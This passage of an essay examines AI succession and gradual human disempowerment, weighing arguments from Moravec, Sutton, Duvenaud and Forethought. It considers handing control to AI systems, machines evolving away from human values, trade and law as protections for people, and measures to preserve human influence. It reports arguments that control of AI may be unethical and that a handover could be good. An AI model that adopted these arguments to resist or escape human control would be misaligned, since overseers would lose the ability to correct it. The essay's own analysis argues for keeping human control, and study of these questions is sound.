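Machines would also have to keep the right goals. You On AI Field Guide's *Mind Children* quotes Moravec's expectation that they would "share our goals and values". But in his 1994 essay, he predicts that machines far from Earth would redesign themselves and compete, and that their basic principles would slowly evolve through natural selection. Principles that helped machines survive would spread, whether or not humans valued them.

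Duvenaud fears that such competition would favour "locust-like" beings that care only about growth. Moravec was more hopeful because he thought a machine that lived for centuries would want a reputation for honesty. Wanting that reputation is a good reason for machines to treat their trading partners decently, but it protects humans only if other machines also care how humans are treated.

### Whether control is part of the value

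Sutton warns against thinking that humans should always have their way because they were here first. He points out that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and suggests that they concentrate on their own lives and families. But most individuals having little influence is different from humanity having none. The people who control nuclear weapons are human, and others can sometimes replace them or change their minds.

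Sutton concedes that change should be voluntary, not imposed. If billions of people must be free to refuse succession, their consent is part of what makes it acceptable, and humans stay in control of the most important decision. They could perhaps give up control later, but nobody could take it from them before they agreed.

Duvenaud gives a practical reason for humans to keep control. If they are flourishing and decide that some strange new form of intelligence would be wonderful, they can create it then. This argument depends on humans being able to recognise a better future. Wiblin objects that if some things are valuable whatever anyone believes, machines could create a good future that no human had endorsed.

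Forethought, a research organisation, develops a similar argument for handing control to AI systems that reflect on morality. It argues that the future these systems create might seem alien, but human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and a handover need only be better than the alternative. However, it is hard to verify beforehand that the systems' moral judgement is good, and a mistaken handover may be permanent, whereas a mistaken delay can be ended later.

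Delay also loses little, even if we accept the succession argument's premises. If a good successor civilisation would last a billion years, waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of that time. If value builds up steadily, the wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a good successor by more than about a millionth of that chance. This calculation leaves out the people alive today who might die sooner without advanced AI, and the risk of another catastrophe during the wait.

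Much of the disagreement is about what counts as losing. Duvenaud puts the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%. If he thought a lively future of competing intelligences was good in itself, he would lower his estimate to 5% to 10%. These are personal guesses, but they show how much his pessimism depends on what he values.

Sutton also objects that control may wrong the machines. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If such systems have interests, people should take those interests into account. But a society can forbid cruelty to a group without giving that group the power to govern everyone else.

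### Living well through trade and law

One position between permanent human control and succession is that people could live well under reliable laws and trade with machines without directing the whole future. Moravec describes an early version for life on Earth, in which robot-run companies would do the work, human voters would tax them, and everyone would receive a pension as the retirement age gradually fell towards birth. People would write laws into the companies' software and require law-abiding companies to suppress any that broke the rules.

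Moravec's version still gives people a great deal of control, because they can vote on taxes and laws and robots cannot. That control weakens beyond Earth, where he expects machines that have left human customers and taxes behind to alter themselves until the old laws matter less. People on Earth might then depend on those machines' goodwill.

According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton believes that humans and AI can coexist through decentralised cooperation, and that calls for central control risk creating authoritarian power. Forethought instead suggests dividing space, so that current values govern the region around Earth and distant regions go towards whatever is most valuable. This would give both sides most of what they want, but people would need a way to enforce the deal once the machines had become much more powerful.

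Trade alone is a weak protection for humans. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work that requires it to give up the least. But these gains do not guarantee anyone a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of human work for one cent, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that. Duvenaud adds that dealing with slow and unreliable humans could cost more than their work was worth.

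People could instead live on income from property. In Wiblin's version of this argument, if humans own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and become richer than ever. Duvenaud replies that they would resemble a "useless head of state" for an economy they did not understand, and that others might stop respecting their ownership. History gives some support to this worry. The United States signed many treaties with Native American nations and broke a large number of them once it was strong enough.

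Even people with secure incomes might not be able to afford enough land or energy. If a person's income grew by 2% a year while the price of land rose by 5%, that income would buy less than a quarter as much land after 50 years. Entertainment and medicine might still become cheaper. Landowners would gain from the higher price of land, so renters would be at risk first.

Supporters of trade and law can answer that a much larger economy could easily support humans with a small share of its output. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument against humans keeping such a share forever. But he thinks machines or governments with the power to refuse even this small share might eventually call it "criminally decadent" to spend an acre and its energy on one family when the same resources could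 support millions of digital minds.

People could therefore live well for a long time through trade and law without controlling the whole future. To make those lives secure, they would need enough power to enforce the laws that protect them, which is a form of human control.

### Keeping influence real

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure the loss of human influence before it becomes obvious. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how complicated laws have become. But an AI system that makes thousands of decisions may still be carrying out people's wishes. A better measure would track what happens when those wishes change, such as how often policy changes after voters reject it.

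Duvenaud says a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index is difficult to design because its designers must define what a group wants and what would have happened otherwise. He is also helping to train language models only on texts from before a cutoff date, such as 1930. Researchers can ask such a model to predict headlines from 1940 and compare its predictions with the real headlines. If a method works on past decades, they could apply it to the next one and perhaps foresee a loss of influence.

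*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) focuses on keeping people able to govern. Its proposals include long-term planning budgets that governments cannot divert in a crisis, a requirement that humans debate important decisions themselves, and barriers that stop economic power from turning into political power. In Sahoo's simulation, existing kinds of protection delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast.

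Compulsory debate could become theatre if legislators just read out what their AI advisers had written. A parliament could check for this by planting errors in the advice a committee receives. If members rarely caught them, longer debate would be unlikely to help.

Other measures would give people more ways to act together and more choice about whom they depend on. Unions, local newspapers and community groups help people notice a shared problem and press for change. Competition law can stop a few companies from controlling every useful AI service.

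Competition is the main objection to all these proposals. Two equally large companies might reinvest their profits, with one keeping careful human review and growing by 4% a year while the other drops it and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the company with human review would be more than twice its original size, but its share of their combined business would have fallen from a half to about a quarter. Most decisions would then be made without human review, even though the first company never dismissed its reviewers. In this way, a whole economy could lose human influence even if each company applied the operational continuity argument only to itself.

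The result depends on review being a net cost. Reviewers who prevent expensive mistakes can help their company grow. But a society that wants human influence for its own sake, even when machines make fewer mistakes, will have to protect it with rules that apply to all competing companies. Labour laws work this way, since an employer who follows them does not lose business to a local rival who is free to ignore them.

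Rules that apply in only one country leave it exposed to competition from others. States could agree to limit how much authority they give to AI, and use inspections or specialised computer hardware to check compliance without revealing all their secrets. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) goes further and proposes not building artificial general intelligence at all. If countries kept to that, there would be no general substitute for human work, which is what drives gradual disempowerment. But a country that broke the agreement could gain a large advantage, so the others would need to detect violations early.

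Sutton's warning about central control applies to any body that enforces such limits, because its leaders could abuse their power. Separate national inspectors who check one another would be safer than a single authority, though they might act more slowly. Duvenaud thinks institutions need to improve before people lose their economic importance. Workers can still strike, soldiers can still refuse orders, and governments still need taxes on wages, so people have much more power to demand these protections now than they would after machines had replaced them.
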